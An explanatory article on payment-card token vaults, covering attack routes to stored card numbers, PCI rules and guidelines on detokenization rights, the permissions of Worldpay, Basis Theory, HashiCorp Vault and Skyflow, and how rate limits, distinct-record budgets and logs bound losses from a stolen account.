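# Token vaults as targets and the control of detokenization rights

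## What a token vault is and why it attracts attackers

Tokenization protects a secret by keeping the real value in one guarded place and giving every other system a substitute, called a token. The token is useless to anyone who cannot exchange it for the secret. Payment companies use tokenization mainly for the primary account number (PAN), the full number of a payment card. A shop can attach a token to an order, search for it and include it in a refund request while the PAN stays elsewhere. The same idea works for other secrets. For instance, an agent secret proxy holds credentials such as passwords and adds them to an AI agent's outgoing requests, so the agent never receives them.

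A token vault stores real secrets and a record of which token stands for which secret. Detokenization is the exchange of a token for its secret, and a detokenization right is permission for a person or program to have that exchange made. In a reveal, the vault returns the secret to whoever asked for it. In use without reveal, the vault applies the secret itself, for example to charge a card, and returns only the result.

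The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the card industry's security rules, favours use without reveal where a merchant can manage with it (*PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines*, 2011). Once a token exists, merchants can handle refunds, disputed charges and loyalty schemes without retrieving the card number (PAN). Some work still requires the PAN, and the council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines* (2015) mention fraud investigations, follow-on transactions and anti-money-laundering checks by the merchant's bank. Vaults that serve such work need a reveal interface, meaning a screen, API (an interface for other programs) or export function through which an authorized party can read real secrets.

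### From token back to card number

Suppose a fraud analyst at a shop wants to compare a disputed order with a list of stolen cards. The order record contains only the token 7aF1Zx118523mw4cwl5x2, which the PCI Security Standards Council uses as a sample token for the PAN 3124 005917 23387. The 2011 guidelines describe the way back in four steps:

1. The analyst's application sends the token to the tokenization system, along with authentication information.
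2. The tokenization system checks that information. If the check fails, the process stops and the system logs the failure.
3. The system looks up the token in the vault and retrieves the PAN. If it finds no such token, it stops and logs that too.
4. The system returns the PAN to the application.

The second step checks that the request carries valid authentication information, so a thief who has stolen that information passes just as the analyst's application does. After the last step, the PAN is on a machine outside the vault, where the vault's defences no longer protect it.

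Because the vault contains PANs as well as tokens, it "often presents the most attractive target for attackers", according to the guidelines, and its compromise could compromise the entire tokenization system. The PCI Security Standards Council adds that a vault may warrant controls beyond those in the ordinary card standard. Tokens are generally worthless to a thief, but the Council notes that some can themselves start a payment. A thief who steals one of these and can submit it may be able to commit fraud without learning the PAN, so allowing tokens to be used without revealing the PAN protects the PAN better than it prevents fraud.

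### Four routes to the secrets

An attacker can copy the vault's database, take its keys, compromise its software, or call its detokenization interface with valid rights. Each attack requires a different defence.

A copied database is of limited use if the operator has encrypted the secrets and kept the key elsewhere. *Encryption at rest*, a white paper from the security firm NCC Group (Pettitt, 2017), gives the 2013 theft of Adobe's customer passwords as an example. The key never appeared in public, which suggests that Adobe had stored it apart from the data. But equal passwords produced equal encrypted values, and users' password hints were stored next to them in plain text, so one user's careless hint could reveal the password of everyone who had chosen the same one.

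Storing keys near the data undoes this protection. Pettitt writes that the attackers who broke into the dating site Ashley Madison in 2015 found encryption keys in easily accessible places on the company's network and decrypted data the company had thought safe. The key matters even more in tokenization systems that have no table of PANs to steal. These systems compute each token from the PAN with a secret key and can later reverse the computation; the PCI Security Standards Council calls the results reversible cryptographic tokens. A thief who stole the key could then recover the PAN from every current and future token made with it. The thief would still have to collect the tokens, but these are stored in ordinary business systems that the merchant may guard less closely.

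An attacker who compromises the vault software may not need either theft, because the software handles real secrets. The attacker could make it skip the authentication check or forward a copy of each PAN that passes through. The 2015 guidelines therefore call for integrity checks on critical code, including the API code, and for every exchange to go through an evaluated API that applies the access rules uniformly. An attacker can also steal card numbers before they reach the vault. Pettitt describes a seller of building materials that stored only tokens and left the card data with an outside processor. The attacker edited the shop's payment page so that it sent each card number to a second server as the customer typed it.

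An attacker with valid rights can call the reveal interface without exploiting a technical flaw in the vault. The attacker may have stolen or bought a login, or may be an employee who already has one. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on more than 150,000 publicly recorded security incidents, finds that compromised user credentials have been the most common means of intrusion over the past decade, at 43% to 60% of incidents. That share covers intrusions of every kind, so it indicates how often attackers obtain a valid login but is weak evidence of how often they use one to reach a vault.

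Encryption at rest, which encrypts data stored on a disk, does not stop this fourth kind of attack. It protects against someone who gets the disk or the database files without the running system. While the system runs, the database software holds the key in memory and decrypts the answer to each query it accepts. It cannot distinguish a legitimate query from a malicious one made with the same login. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells users of its S3 storage service that a request with valid permissions reads encrypted and unencrypted files in the same way. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the intent of PCI DSS Requirement 3.4.1?* (2014) likewise explains that disk encryption decrypts information automatically when an authorized user requests it.

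The card rules address part of the problem. According to the unofficial copy in WithPCI's *3.5.1.2 Disk-level or partition-level encryption*, version 4.0.1 of the standard accepts disk-level encryption alone only on removable media. On fixed disks, the operator must also make the PAN unreadable by another method, such as encrypting the individual database field. This keeps the PAN from a thief who can read the disk through the operating system but cannot use the vault. It doesn't stop a valid reveal request, because the vault is designed to decrypt the field in response.

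### Copies and partitions

Whether a single vault makes theft more or less likely depends on what it replaces. The following example uses one million cards and assumes that any system holding card data has a 2% chance of a breach each year, which Claims Journal (2020) reported as the Cyentia Institute's estimate for small and mid-sized companies. It also assumes that a breach exposes everything in the system.

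| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Expected cards exposed in a year | Most cards lost in one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vault | 2% | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 systems, each with a full copy | 33% | about 332,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 systems, each with a separate twentieth | 33% | 20,000 | 50,000 |

The 33% is one minus the chance that all twenty systems go the year without a breach, or 1 − 0.98^20. When each system holds a full copy, as when a company's order, refund and loyalty systems all store the same card numbers, any one breach exposes the whole million. Replacing the copies with a vault therefore cuts the yearly chance of that exposure by a factor of more than sixteen.

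Twenty shops with separate customers, each holding 50,000 cards, are in a different position. If each shop has a 2% chance of a breach each year, the expected loss is 20 × 2% × 50,000, or 20,000 cards a year. A shared vault holding all million cards has the same expected loss at the same 2% risk, but the pattern of losses is very different. The separate shops have no breaches in about two years out of three, exactly one in 27% of years, and two or more in 6%. The shared vault has no breach in 98% of years and loses all million cards in the other 2%.

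Splitting can also mean dividing each secret into pieces, so that no one store holds anything usable. Levitin, Hausken and colleagues (2012) study this arrangement in *Data survivability vs. security in information systems*, where a thief needs every piece to use the information. Splitting a card list into twenty parts doesn't give the same protection, because each stolen part contains complete card numbers that a thief can use.

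The 2% may well be too low. The Cyentia Institute estimated that a typical firm had a 9.3% chance of a significant incident within a year in 2024, up from 2.5% in 2008. At 9.3%, the twenty systems would have an 86% chance of at least one breach, and the expected loss would be 93,000 cards for either one vault or twenty partitions. But the estimate overstates the risk of losing a whole database, because it includes ransomware, system failures and other events that may not expose any cards. The vault and the partitions have the same expected loss whatever the rate. This tie could break, or mean something different, if any of three further assumptions fails: that breaches are independent, that all systems are equally well defended, and that attackers do not care how large the prize is.

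The twenty systems are not independent if they share a weakness, such as the same software or supplier. In the extreme case, they all fail together or not at all. Dividing the cards among them still gives an expected loss of 20,000 cards, because averages add up whether or not the failures are linked, but there is now a 2% chance of losing every card, as with a single vault. If each system instead holds a full copy, the chance of losing everything falls from 33% towards 2%. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) describes the 2016 attack on the domain-name company Dyn, which disrupted some 69 internet companies at once because they all relied on Dyn to direct users to their sites. Twenty separate databases behind one login provider would have a similar shared weakness.

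A vault and the shops it serves are also unlikely to have equal defences. A specialist vault operator may be far better at security than a shop, and if its yearly chance of a breach is 1% against the shops' 2%, pooling halves the expected loss. Size alone is a poor guide to how well a firm defends itself. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), a blog post from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, finds that security scores are fairly high for very small firms, dip for those with revenue of $1 million to $10 million, and rise sharply for the largest. The scores come from a commercial rating model, not from counts of breaches, and the post suggests that the smallest firms may score well mostly because few attackers target them.

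The assumption about attackers is the weakest of the three. *Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020) models an attacker who chooses how much to spend. An attack of strength a against defences of strength D succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−a/D). If the stored assets are worth Q and the thief can cash in a fraction r of them, the attacker does best to spend until the chance of success reaches 1 − D/(rQ), and does not attack at all if rQ is smaller than D. If a vault holds twenty times the assets behind unchanged defences, a 2% chance of a breach becomes 95%. If the twenty shops pool their defences along with their cards, and the defences simply add up, the chance of a breach and the expected share of cards lost both stay at 2%. Pooling then lowers the expected loss only if a large operator gets more protection for its money than twenty small ones do. Real attackers cannot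 scale up their effort this smoothly, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the 95% figure.

Incident data are consistent with attackers preferring targets that have more to steal. The Cyentia Institute finds an incident rate per firm 620 times higher among the largest corporations. These companies also have more employees, machines and disclosure duties than small firms, so the amount there is to steal explains only some unknown part of the gap.

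### The case for pooling and the case against

A vault reduces the number of places a merchant has to defend. A merchant that keeps PANs only at the point of capture and in the vault has two places to secure and monitor, where it might otherwise have dozens. A specialist can also afford staff and monitoring that a small shop cannot. Geer and colleagues accept this argument up to a point and calculate where it stops holding. In their example, a large provider repels 99.9% of attacks and a small firm 75%. If the small firm would face one attack on its own, it is safer with the provider as long as the provider faces no more than 287 in the same period. Beyond that, the provider is more likely to be breached. The rates are invented, and no vault operator publishes the real ones, but the calculation shows how many more attacks a much better defender can face and still be the safer choice.

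Geer and colleagues cite evidence against pooling from data on 300 enterprises. Large organizations took a median of 157 days longer than small ones to patch three quarters of the known flaws that attackers had not yet exploited. Brolley and colleagues find that a single platform in a large market suffers fewer successful attacks than competing platforms would, because it invests more in security. The clients in their model still prefer several platforms, because these charge lower fees and expose only part of a client's assets in any one breach.

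Vendors of vaultless tokenization make the most sweeping case against vaults, and they have a product to sell. Ubiq Security's *Vaulted vs Vaultless Tokenization* argues that a vault puts the data, the mappings and the retrieval interface into one system that can reconstruct everything, whereas Ubiq's approach spreads that power over many keys and policies. Removing the database does prevent attackers from copying it. The rest of the comparison is lopsided, because it compares a vault whose single interface can reveal any value with a vaultless system whose keys are narrowly limited. A vault operator can also limit each caller's rights and encrypt each customer's data under a separate key. A vaultless system that used one key for everything would be as concentrated as any vault. Ubiq Security itself lists the risk of a compromised program extracting data through its legitimate access to keys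 or an API. With or without a vault, the damage such a program can do depends on which tokens it may exchange for the original data, and how many.

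## How payment rules and commercial vaults restrict detokenization

The card industry's rules control in some detail who may exchange a token for a PAN, but they do not limit how many PANs one person or program may obtain this way. Commercial vaults add their own permissions. The vaults differ most in what they return to a caller, which may be the full PAN, a few of its digits, or only the result of a payment.

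The PCI Security Standards Council's 2015 tokenization guidelines are only advice for companies that build, buy or evaluate tokenization products. A notice on every page states that they do not replace any of the council's standards. The binding text is the council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which covers card data whether or not a company uses tokens.

### The 2015 guidelines

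Each guideline comes with a test for an evaluator to carry out, which often shows how much the guideline requires in practice. Guidelines prefixed GT apply to all tokenization products, and those prefixed RN apply to vaults that find a PAN by looking up its token in a table.

GT 10 restricts the system to authenticated callers. A product should give every person and program a unique identifier, link that identifier to its holder, and validate the claimed identity before granting access. An investigator could then tell whether a request came from a fraud analyst's application or a nightly billing job.

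For human users, GT 10.3 calls for multi-factor authentication, meaning at least two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and a hardware key. Two passwords do not count, and the product should not fall back to a single factor when one fails. This applies to both detokenization requests and administration. But the product only has to support multi-factor authentication, so an operator could buy a conforming product and leave it switched off.

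For programs, GT 10.4 calls for mutual authentication, in which the vault and the calling system prove their identities to each other. This stops an unknown server from posing as the billing system, but not an intruder who has taken over the real one, because that machine still passes the check.

GT 10.1 requires every exchange to go through an evaluated API. To test this, the evaluator compares the actual interfaces with the documented ones and checks that the access rules can control each of them. A forgotten test interface that returned PANs without applying the rules would fail the test.

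Role-based access (RN 2B) then determines which callers may obtain a PAN. The operator defines roles such as system administrator or security administrator, attaches rights to each, and assigns them to people. The evaluator has to judge whether the roles are adequate. A role usually reflects a kind of work rather than a particular case, so an analyst with ten disputes to examine today may hold a detokenization right over every PAN in the vault.

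Every request to tokenize or detokenize should leave a log entry, and the entry should not contain the PAN (GT 10.2.1). Otherwise the log would become a second store of card numbers. Even part of a PAN can reveal too much. Suppose each token keeps the last four digits of a 16-digit PAN and the log shows the first six. Someone who can read both knows ten digits, which leaves a million possibilities for the other six, and the card number's check digit cuts that to 100,000. The guideline therefore accepts a shortened PAN in the log only if it shows no digits beyond those in the token, or if the operator isolates the log so that access to it does not give access to the tokenization data.

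Under GT 6, the product should detect irregular mapping requests, record them and alert staff. The vendor has to document normal behaviour, and the product needs rules that detect departures from it. The evaluator then tries to trigger an alert, for example by exceeding a frequency threshold. The guideline lets the vendor choose the threshold, so a product that alerts staff after 50 reveals in an hour and one that waits for 50,000 could both pass if their alerts worked as documented. GT 6 also does not require the product to block the requests that trigger an alert.

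Two more guidelines concern the stored data. RN 1D applies when an operator runs several vaults, for example one for each merchant. The vaults should be statistically independent, so that knowing the tokens in one does not help anyone work out the PANs in another. The guideline does not require a separate vault for each merchant, but the PCI Security Standards Council warns that using one vault for many customers makes a compromise more likely to affect them all. RN 3C calls for equivalent protection of all copies, including backups. Its test is undemanding, because the evaluator only has to verify that documentation describes how to protect the copies.

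In *Tokenization Guidance*, Lane (2011) of the security research firm Securosis sharply criticized the Council's earlier guidance, from 2011. He praised its explanation of how tokenization works, but his main complaint was that it didn't explain which of merchants' systems would be exempt from PCI DSS audits once they used tokens. He also objected that it gave no criteria for judging a tokenization system and made merchants ultimately responsible for products they lacked the expertise to assess.

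The 2015 guidelines partly address the complaint about criteria, since each guideline has an evaluation procedure. They also call for vendors to provide a reliable way to tell tokens from PANs, which Lane had noted was missing. But they expressly exclude audit scope, and they treat encrypted PANs as a class of token, whereas Lane held that an encrypted value is not a token. His reasoning bears on detokenization rights. Companies store encrypted PANs because they will need the originals at some point, so at least one of their systems must be able to reach the vault or the keys.

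### Binding requirements on reading PANs

PCI DSS version 4.0.1, dated June 2024, was still current in mid-2026. In its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the PCI Security Standards Council invited comments until 20 July on whether to revise the standard, including whether AI's impact warrants changes to specific requirements.

Under Requirement 3.4.1, a screen, receipt or report may show at most the BIN (the opening digits, which identify the bank that issued the card) and the last four digits, unless the viewer has a legitimate business need to see more. The company must keep a list of the roles that need more, with a reason for each. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can the full payment card number be displayed within a browser window?* gives the example of a customer service representative who may have to check that a number was entered correctly before completing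 a sale. The screen should then time out so that the number does not stay visible indefinitely.

Two other requirements make bulk reading harder. Staff who connect remotely must not be able to copy PANs to their own drives unless they have explicit authorization and a defined business need (3.4.2). Ordinary users may query stored card data only through applications or other programmed methods that restrict what they can do, and only the responsible administrators may query the database directly (7.2.6). The PCI Security Standards Council says that misuse of query access "has been a regular cause of data breaches".

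Much of the standard distinguishes between people's accounts and the accounts that programs use. The people's accounts come under closer control:

| | Accounts of people | Accounts of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | The least the job requires (7.2.2) | The least the program needs to operate (7.2.5) |
| Review of rights | At least every six months (7.2.4) | At an interval set by the company's own risk analysis (7.2.5.1) |
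| Multi-factor authentication | Required for network access to systems with card data, with some exceptions (8.4.2) | Not required for automated functions (8.4.2) |

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an automated billing job cannot confirm a login on a phone. But whoever compromises a program's account gets all of its access, and the PCI Security Standards Council considers such accounts inherently riskier than people's accounts because they often reach systems that employees cannot. The council suggests restricting when a program's account works and on which computers, but the standard does not require this.

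PCI DSS also requires a log of all access to card data by individual users (10.2.1.1). Each entry must record the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the attempt succeeded, where it came from, and the "identity or name of affected data, system component, resource, or service" (10.2.2). An entry that named only the database would seem to satisfy that wording, although it would not show which PANs the user read. The 2015 guidelines are broader in that they recommend logging every detokenization request, including those from programs.

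Companies must use automated tools at least once a day to review the logs of systems that handle card data (10.4.1 and 10.4.1.1). They must keep the logs for at least twelve months, with the latest three months immediately available (10.5.1), because compromises often go unnoticed for a long time.

A vault operator that serves many customers on shared systems must also ensure that each customer can reach only its own card data, and it must not enter a customer's environment without authorization. It must have testers try to break through this separation every six months. Each customer must have its own logs, which other customers cannot see. The required separation is logical, so software may enforce it within shared machines and databases, and customers do not need separate vaults.

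None of these requirements limits how many PANs an authorized account may read. The closest is an exception to the multi-factor authentication rule, which exempts staff accounts on shop terminals if they can reach only one card number at a time, for a single transaction. The exception implies that access to one card is less dangerous than access to many, but the standard does not distinguish between larger numbers of cards.

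### Permissions in four products

According to *Detokenize*, by the payment processor Worldpay, a merchant that wants to read PANs must ask its account manager for an additional set of credentials, which work only for detokenization. Worldpay refuses detokenization requests made with the merchant's ordinary credentials. With the right credentials and masking turned off, the response contains the full PAN, the cardholder's name, the expiry date and the billing address. A thief therefore cannot read PANs with the credentials a web shop uses to take payments, but can with the detokenization credentials. Worldpay's instructions mention no way to restrict the detokenization credentials to particular tokens or to a limited period.

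Basis Theory runs vaults for other companies, whose programs connect as "applications" with their own API keys. Basis Theory's *Access Controls* describes separate permissions for reading a token and for using it. By default, an application with the read permission gets a masked value, such as the last four digits, or no value if the token has no mask. The use permission makes the full value available to two Basis Theory services: a proxy, which can pass the value to another company's API, and reactors, which run the customer's code on Basis Theory's servers. A customer can therefore let a program send card data to a payment processor without letting the program read it.

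This separation depends on how the customer sets up the proxy or reactor. If a program could direct the proxy to any server it chose, or write reactor code that returned the PAN, its permission to use the PAN would amount to a right to reveal it.

Customers can refine these permissions with access rules. Each rule applies to a container, which works like a folder of tokens, and determines whether a read returns nothing, a masked value or the full value. Basis Theory's *Control Data Access* gives an example in which a single application receives no data for government users, full values for employees and masked values for all other users. The vault applies the first matching rule and refuses the request if none matches. A broad rule that revealed everything under "users" would therefore expose the government records if it came first.

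According to Basis Theory's *Detokenize*, an application needs the read permission on each token's container to detokenize several tokens in one request. A quota limits the number of tokens per request, and Basis Theory's *Platform Limits* lists the default as five. A caller who wants more can send another request, because the quota doesn't limit the total. Basis Theory also limits the rate of requests, and one of its published limits is 100 a minute for each API key.

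Basis Theory retains logs for 24 hours by default, far short of the twelve months PCI DSS requires. It can adjust this period, and its internal records may go back further. But a customer that relied on the default would have little to examine if it discovered a theft a week later.

A browser or mobile app can get temporary access through a session. The customer's server authorizes the session, which expires after three minutes by default, and can restrict it to a single token. Basis Theory warns that a valid session does not prove that the user owns the token, so the server has to check the user's identity and right to the data before authorizing the session. A mistake in that check would let one user see another's card.

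By default, a Basis Theory API key works from any internet address, so anyone who obtains a leaked key can use it. A customer can limit an application that runs on its own servers to a list of up to ten addresses or address ranges. Basis Theory advises against adding its own addresses to the list, because the code it runs for all its customers sends requests from those addresses. A thief could open an account and use a stolen key from an approved address.

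HashiCorp Vault is software that stores and controls access to secrets. HashiCorp's *Tokenization transform* describes a default mode in which Vault generates a random token, derives an encryption key from that token and a root key, and stores the encrypted secret. To recover the secret, a caller must submit the token so that Vault can derive the key again. A thief who copies the stored data and steals the root key still cannot read the secrets without the tokens.

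This protects against theft of the vault's contents, but not against an intruder who breaks into an order system that holds the tokens and has permission to detokenize them.

The exportable mode removes this protection to allow bulk recovery. Vault can then decrypt every stored value without receiving the tokens, and an operator can retrieve all the values with an export function. HashiCorp recommends the mode only to operators who must be able to recover everything in an emergency. It creates a single right that covers the whole store, but an operator who uses the default mode and loses its tokens also loses the secrets.

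Vault also lets operators give tokens an expiry date, and HashiCorp recommends that a card's token expire with the card. After that date, Vault no longer decodes the token and can delete the stored value, so data from old cards does not accumulate.

Skyflow, another vault provider, can tie a reveal to the person a program is acting for. Skyflow argues that ordinary access controls are too broad because they ignore working relationships. For example, a nurse needs the records of several patients, but a system that cannot identify her patients tends to expose many more. Under Skyflow's "context-aware authorization", a program obtains an access credential that contains details such as the end user's identity. According to Skyflow, the vault's policies can refer to those details, and the customer can trace requests to individual users even when they all come through one program's account.

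Skyflow's *Authenticate* recommends time-limited credentials of this kind, although Skyflow also offers long-lived API keys. A context value could in principle also identify a purpose, such as by giving a case number. The protection depends on who supplies these details. If a company's own server writes the user's name into the credential, an intruder who controls that server could write any name. The login provider Descope describes a safer arrangement, in which the user's roles come from their login record and Skyflow grants access only if those roles include "Viewer".

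| Product | Who may reveal | What the caller gets | What is capped | What is logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldpay | Holder of the separate detokenization credentials | Full PAN, name, expiry date and billing address | No cap described for this function | No log described for this function |
| Basis Theory | Application or session with the read permission | Nothing, a masked value or the full value, depending on the rule | Five tokens per request by default; rate of requests per API key | Logs kept for 24 hours by default |
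| HashiCorp Vault, default mode | Caller with permission to decode and the token itself | Full value | No number; tokens can expire | No log described for this function |
| HashiCorp Vault, exportable mode | As in default mode, plus any operator who may export | Full value, or all values at once | As in default mode | As in default mode |
| Skyflow | Program whose role and context satisfy the policy | Original value | Lifetime of the access credential, if time-limited | Requests traceable to the end user, if the credential names one |

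Worldpay and HashiCorp may well log these requests, but their descriptions of the function do not cover logging. None of the caps in the table is a distinct-record budget, which would limit how many different secrets one account may reveal in a given period. The closest are Basis Theory's request limits, which slow a caller down but do not cap the total.

The cost of audits may limit detokenization as much as any of these permissions. The 2011 guidelines, as Lane quotes them, bring a merchant's systems within the scope of PCI DSS if the merchant can retrieve the PAN. Worldpay warns that detokenizing exposes a business to high levels of auditing, and Basis Theory gives a similar warning to customers whose applications read full values. Merchants therefore have a financial reason not to ask for a detokenization right. However, the cost of audits does not limit a thief who steals that right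 from a merchant.

### Three jobs at one shop

An online shop might have 80,000 saved cards. A support clerk needs the last four digits to confirm which card a customer used. A billing job charges subscribers every night. The shop is also planning to move to a new vault provider, which will need every PAN.

The clerk does not need a detokenization right. PCI DSS permits a screen to show the last four digits, and the PCI Security Standards Council recommends showing only as many digits as the task requires, so the BIN can stay hidden too. If the shop saved the four digits in its order records when the customer pays, the clerk's screen would never have to contact the vault.

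If the last four digits are only in the vault, the shop can create an application that receives only masked values, as in Basis Theory's *Display Masked Data*. In HashiCorp Vault, the shop could store those digits as metadata, which has its own access permission, and let the clerk's program read the metadata but not the PAN. In either case, a thief who stole the clerk's login would get the last four digits of many cards but no complete numbers.

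The billing job can charge cards without seeing a PAN. With Worldpay, the shop would use its ordinary payment credentials and would not request detokenization credentials. With Basis Theory, the shop would give the job the use permission, restrict that permission to the container with subscribers' cards, and accept the job's API key only from the billing server's address. The job would send its request through a proxy with a fixed destination, and the proxy would insert the PAN and return the payment processor's response.

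HashiCorp's tokenization function instead returns the decoded secret to the caller, so a billing job that called it directly would handle the PAN of every card it charged. To avoid this, the shop could build a small intermediate service that decodes the token, contacts the processor and returns only the result. The shop would then need to guard that service, because it would handle the PANs.

An intruder who controlled the billing job could still charge subscribers' cards, but only until the shop cancelled the key.

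The migration requires detokenization because, under guideline GT 11, tokens from one system should not convert directly into tokens of another independent system. The old vault has to turn each token back into a PAN before the new one can create its own token. Some program therefore temporarily needs the right to retrieve all 80,000 PANs, which the clerk and the billing job should never have.

How the shop obtains this right depends on its current vault. With Worldpay, it would request detokenization credentials for the project, a use Worldpay mentions, and ask Worldpay to cancel them afterwards. With HashiCorp Vault in the default mode, it would first have to collect the tokens from its order system and submit them for decoding. In the exportable mode, an operator could export everything without collecting the tokens first. HashiCorp can also copy data between two of its own stores without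 decrypting it, but the copy works only with the original tokenization setup and its keys, so this would not help a shop changing providers.

With Basis Theory, the shop could create an application for the migration alone, with a rule that reveals full values. It could restrict the API key to the migration server's address and set a date for the vault to delete the application. It might also ask Basis Theory to raise the quota of five tokens per request, since 80,000 cards would otherwise take 16,000 requests. A thief could use the higher quota too, and it applies to the shop's whole environment rather than to one application, so the shop should have it lowered as soon as the transfer is complete.

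## What rate limits and logs can prevent

Basis Theory accepts up to 100 detokenization requests every ten seconds from an API key of the current type, so the shop's 16,000 migration requests could take less than 27 minutes. A thief with the same key and tokens could detokenize them just as fast.

### The time to empty a vault

The shortest time in which one caller can read a whole vault is

T = N / (b × r)

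where N is the number of secrets, b is the number of tokens allowed in each request, and r is the number of requests allowed per second. Suppose a vault holds 10 million cards and accepts 25 tokens per request and 50 requests per second. It can return 1,250 cards a second, so T is 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes. The formula assumes that the thief already has the tokens and that every request succeeds. Collecting the tokens first would take longer, but the rate limit would deserve no credit for that delay.

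Commercial vault providers publish some of these values. Very Good Security's *Resource Limits* lists a maximum of 3,000 requests a minute, or 50 a second. According to the company's *Alias*, the function for revealing several values at once is off by default, so b is normally 1. PCI Proxy's *Vault* allows up to 100 detokenizations in a batch. The last row of the table combines that batch size with an assumed 50 requests a second.

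| Settings | Cards per second | Time to read 10 million cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens per request, 50 requests per second | 1,250 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Basis Theory's defaults: 5 tokens, 10 requests per second | 50 | 55 hours 33 minutes |
| Very Good Security's defaults: 1 token, 50 requests per second | 50 | 55 hours 33 minutes |
| 100 tokens per request, 50 requests per second | 5,000 | 33 minutes |

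Even at the slowest of these rates, a thief who started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at about 1:30 a.m. on Monday.

Operators mostly set rate limits to protect their servers. Basis Theory says it uses them to keep its systems fast and consistent, and Visa limits requests to its DPS processing service to maintain stability and performance. Such a limit has to allow the traffic of the busiest second of the year, and a thief can keep requesting cards at that rate all night. For a thief to need a year to take 10 million cards, the vault would have to release no more than about 19 a minute in total. A fraud team that urgently needed 200 cards would then wait more than ten minutes for them.

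The number of tokens per request matters as much as the number of requests. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, tested how quickly they could find out which phone numbers had WhatsApp accounts. They put 50,000 numbers in each query and checked about 7,000 a second in each session. They therefore sent only about one query every seven seconds per session, so a limit of one request per second would not have slowed them. Using five sessions on a single university server, they found 3.5 billion accounts without meeting an effective limit. WhatsApp faces a similar difficulty to a token vault, because it must answer lookups from its ordinary users.

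Meta (2025) describes a fix for another case, in which a single request could return too many of an account's followers. Capping the results per request forces scrapers (programs that collect data in bulk) to send many more requests, which then trigger the rate limits.

### Four kinds of limit

Meta's *How We Combat Scraping* (2021) distinguishes rate limits, which cap how often someone can use a product in a given period, from data limits, which stop people from getting more data than normal use requires. A vault operator can choose among four limits, and they have very different effects on a thief who has one stolen account and wants to read 10 million cards.

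| Limit | What it caps | Effect on the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | Speed | A delay of hours or days |
| Views per secret | How often anyone may reveal the same card | None, because one view of each card is enough |
| Distinct-record budget | How many different cards an account may reveal in a period | At 2,000 cards a day, the whole vault would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years |
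| Scope | Which cards the account can reach | The thief gets only those cards, at whatever speed |

A cap on views per secret does little against bulk theft. If a vault of 10 million cards lets staff reveal each card three times a month, it permits 30 million reveals, and a thief needs only 10 million to read them all. Lowering the cap to one view would still let the thief read every card, but it would block an analyst who had to reopen a disputed one. The cap is more useful against someone who keeps looking up the same customer.

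A distinct-record budget counts each card only the first time an account reveals it in the period, so the analyst can reopen one disputed card twenty times and use one unit of the budget. WhatsApp adopted this kind of limit after the enumeration study, with counters that restrict how many different accounts a user can query over the lifetime of that user's account. Gegenhuber and colleagues explain that a strict limit on queries would have disrupted normal use, because it treats repeated lookups of the same contacts like lookups of thousands of strangers. The researchers retested the countermeasures and found them effective by early October 2025. WhatsApp estimates the number of accounts queried from a compact statistical summary, because at its scale an exact list of everyone each user had looked up would be large and sensitive. A vault with a budget of 2,000 cards could keep a list of the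 tokens.

Meta's *Rate limiting and query budgeting* shows how much a budget can add to a rate limit. Researchers who use Meta's library of public posts may start one large search a minute, and each can return up to 100,000 results. The rate limit alone would allow about a billion records a week, but a separate budget caps retrieval at 500,000 in any seven days, 2,000 times fewer. Meta doesn't specify that the records counted must be distinct, so this is close to a distinct-record budget but may count repeats.

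Restricting an account's scope limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. If 200 merchants each keep 50,000 cards in the vault, an account that can access only one merchant's cards exposes at most 50,000. A thief taking 1,250 cards a second would have them all in 40 seconds but could get no others. Some jobs can't have a narrow scope. A fraud analyst may need any card in the vault, but only a few dozen on a given day, so a small budget protects more than a scope limit can.

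### The loss bound

With a daily budget in place, the number of cards a thief can take is at most

k × B × d

where k is the number of stolen accounts, B is the budget per account per day, and d is the number of days until the operator revokes access. One account with a budget of 2,000 cards a day, revoked after three days, loses at most 6,000 cards. That is 0.06% of a vault of 10 million. Without the budget, the same thief could have taken everything on the first morning.

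The bound depends on how the operator measures a day. If the budget resets at midnight, a thief who gets in at 11 p.m. can take 2,000 cards before the reset and another 2,000 just after it. Three days of access can span four calendar dates, which raises the maximum to 8,000. A rolling window, which counts the cards detokenized in the previous 24 hours, prevents this.

The number of accounts is harder to control. Meta's *Scraping by the Numbers* (2021) describes phone-number scrapers who spread their activity over many simulated devices to stay below the limits. Fifty stolen accounts with the same budget could take 300,000 cards in three days. An operator can reduce this risk by strictly limiting who receives detokenization rights and by adding an overall budget for each tenant.

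A rate limit's effect also depends on how requests are grouped for counting. Basis Theory counts detokenization requests by the combination of API key and IP address. If each combination has its own allowance, a thief using one stolen key from ten addresses could detokenize data ten times as fast, unless the customer had restricted the key to its own servers.

### Logs and normal behaviour

The operator sets B directly, but d depends on somebody noticing the theft. The PCI Security Standards Council leaves the alert threshold to the vendor under guideline GT 6. Its 2011 guidelines mention that some systems can also slow down or reject abnormal requests.

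Besides the details PCI DSS requires, a useful reveal log records which person or job the account was acting for, the case that justified the request, and whether the vault returned the full value or a masked one. Each token needs its own entry, because a single entry for a batch of 25 would hide how many cards the caller received. If each entry includes the token, the operator can count distinct cards and, after a theft, identify which customers to warn. The accounts the log covers should have no access to it, because a thief using one of them could delete the evidence.

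Logs do not themselves stop a reveal, and they shorten a theft only if someone acts on them in time. UIDAI, which runs India's national identity database, pointed to its logs after journalists bought a login.

An operator needs a baseline to recognize abnormal use. In *Detecting Anomalous Access Patterns in Relational Databases*, Kamra, Terzi and Bertino build one from the queries in a database's audit log. For a vault, the simplest baseline is a count of distinct cards revealed per person per day over several months, with separate figures for each role and for predictable peaks such as the end of the month. Suppose an analyst reveals 40 cards on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. Normal use would rarely trigger an alert set at 70 cards, three standard deviations above the average.

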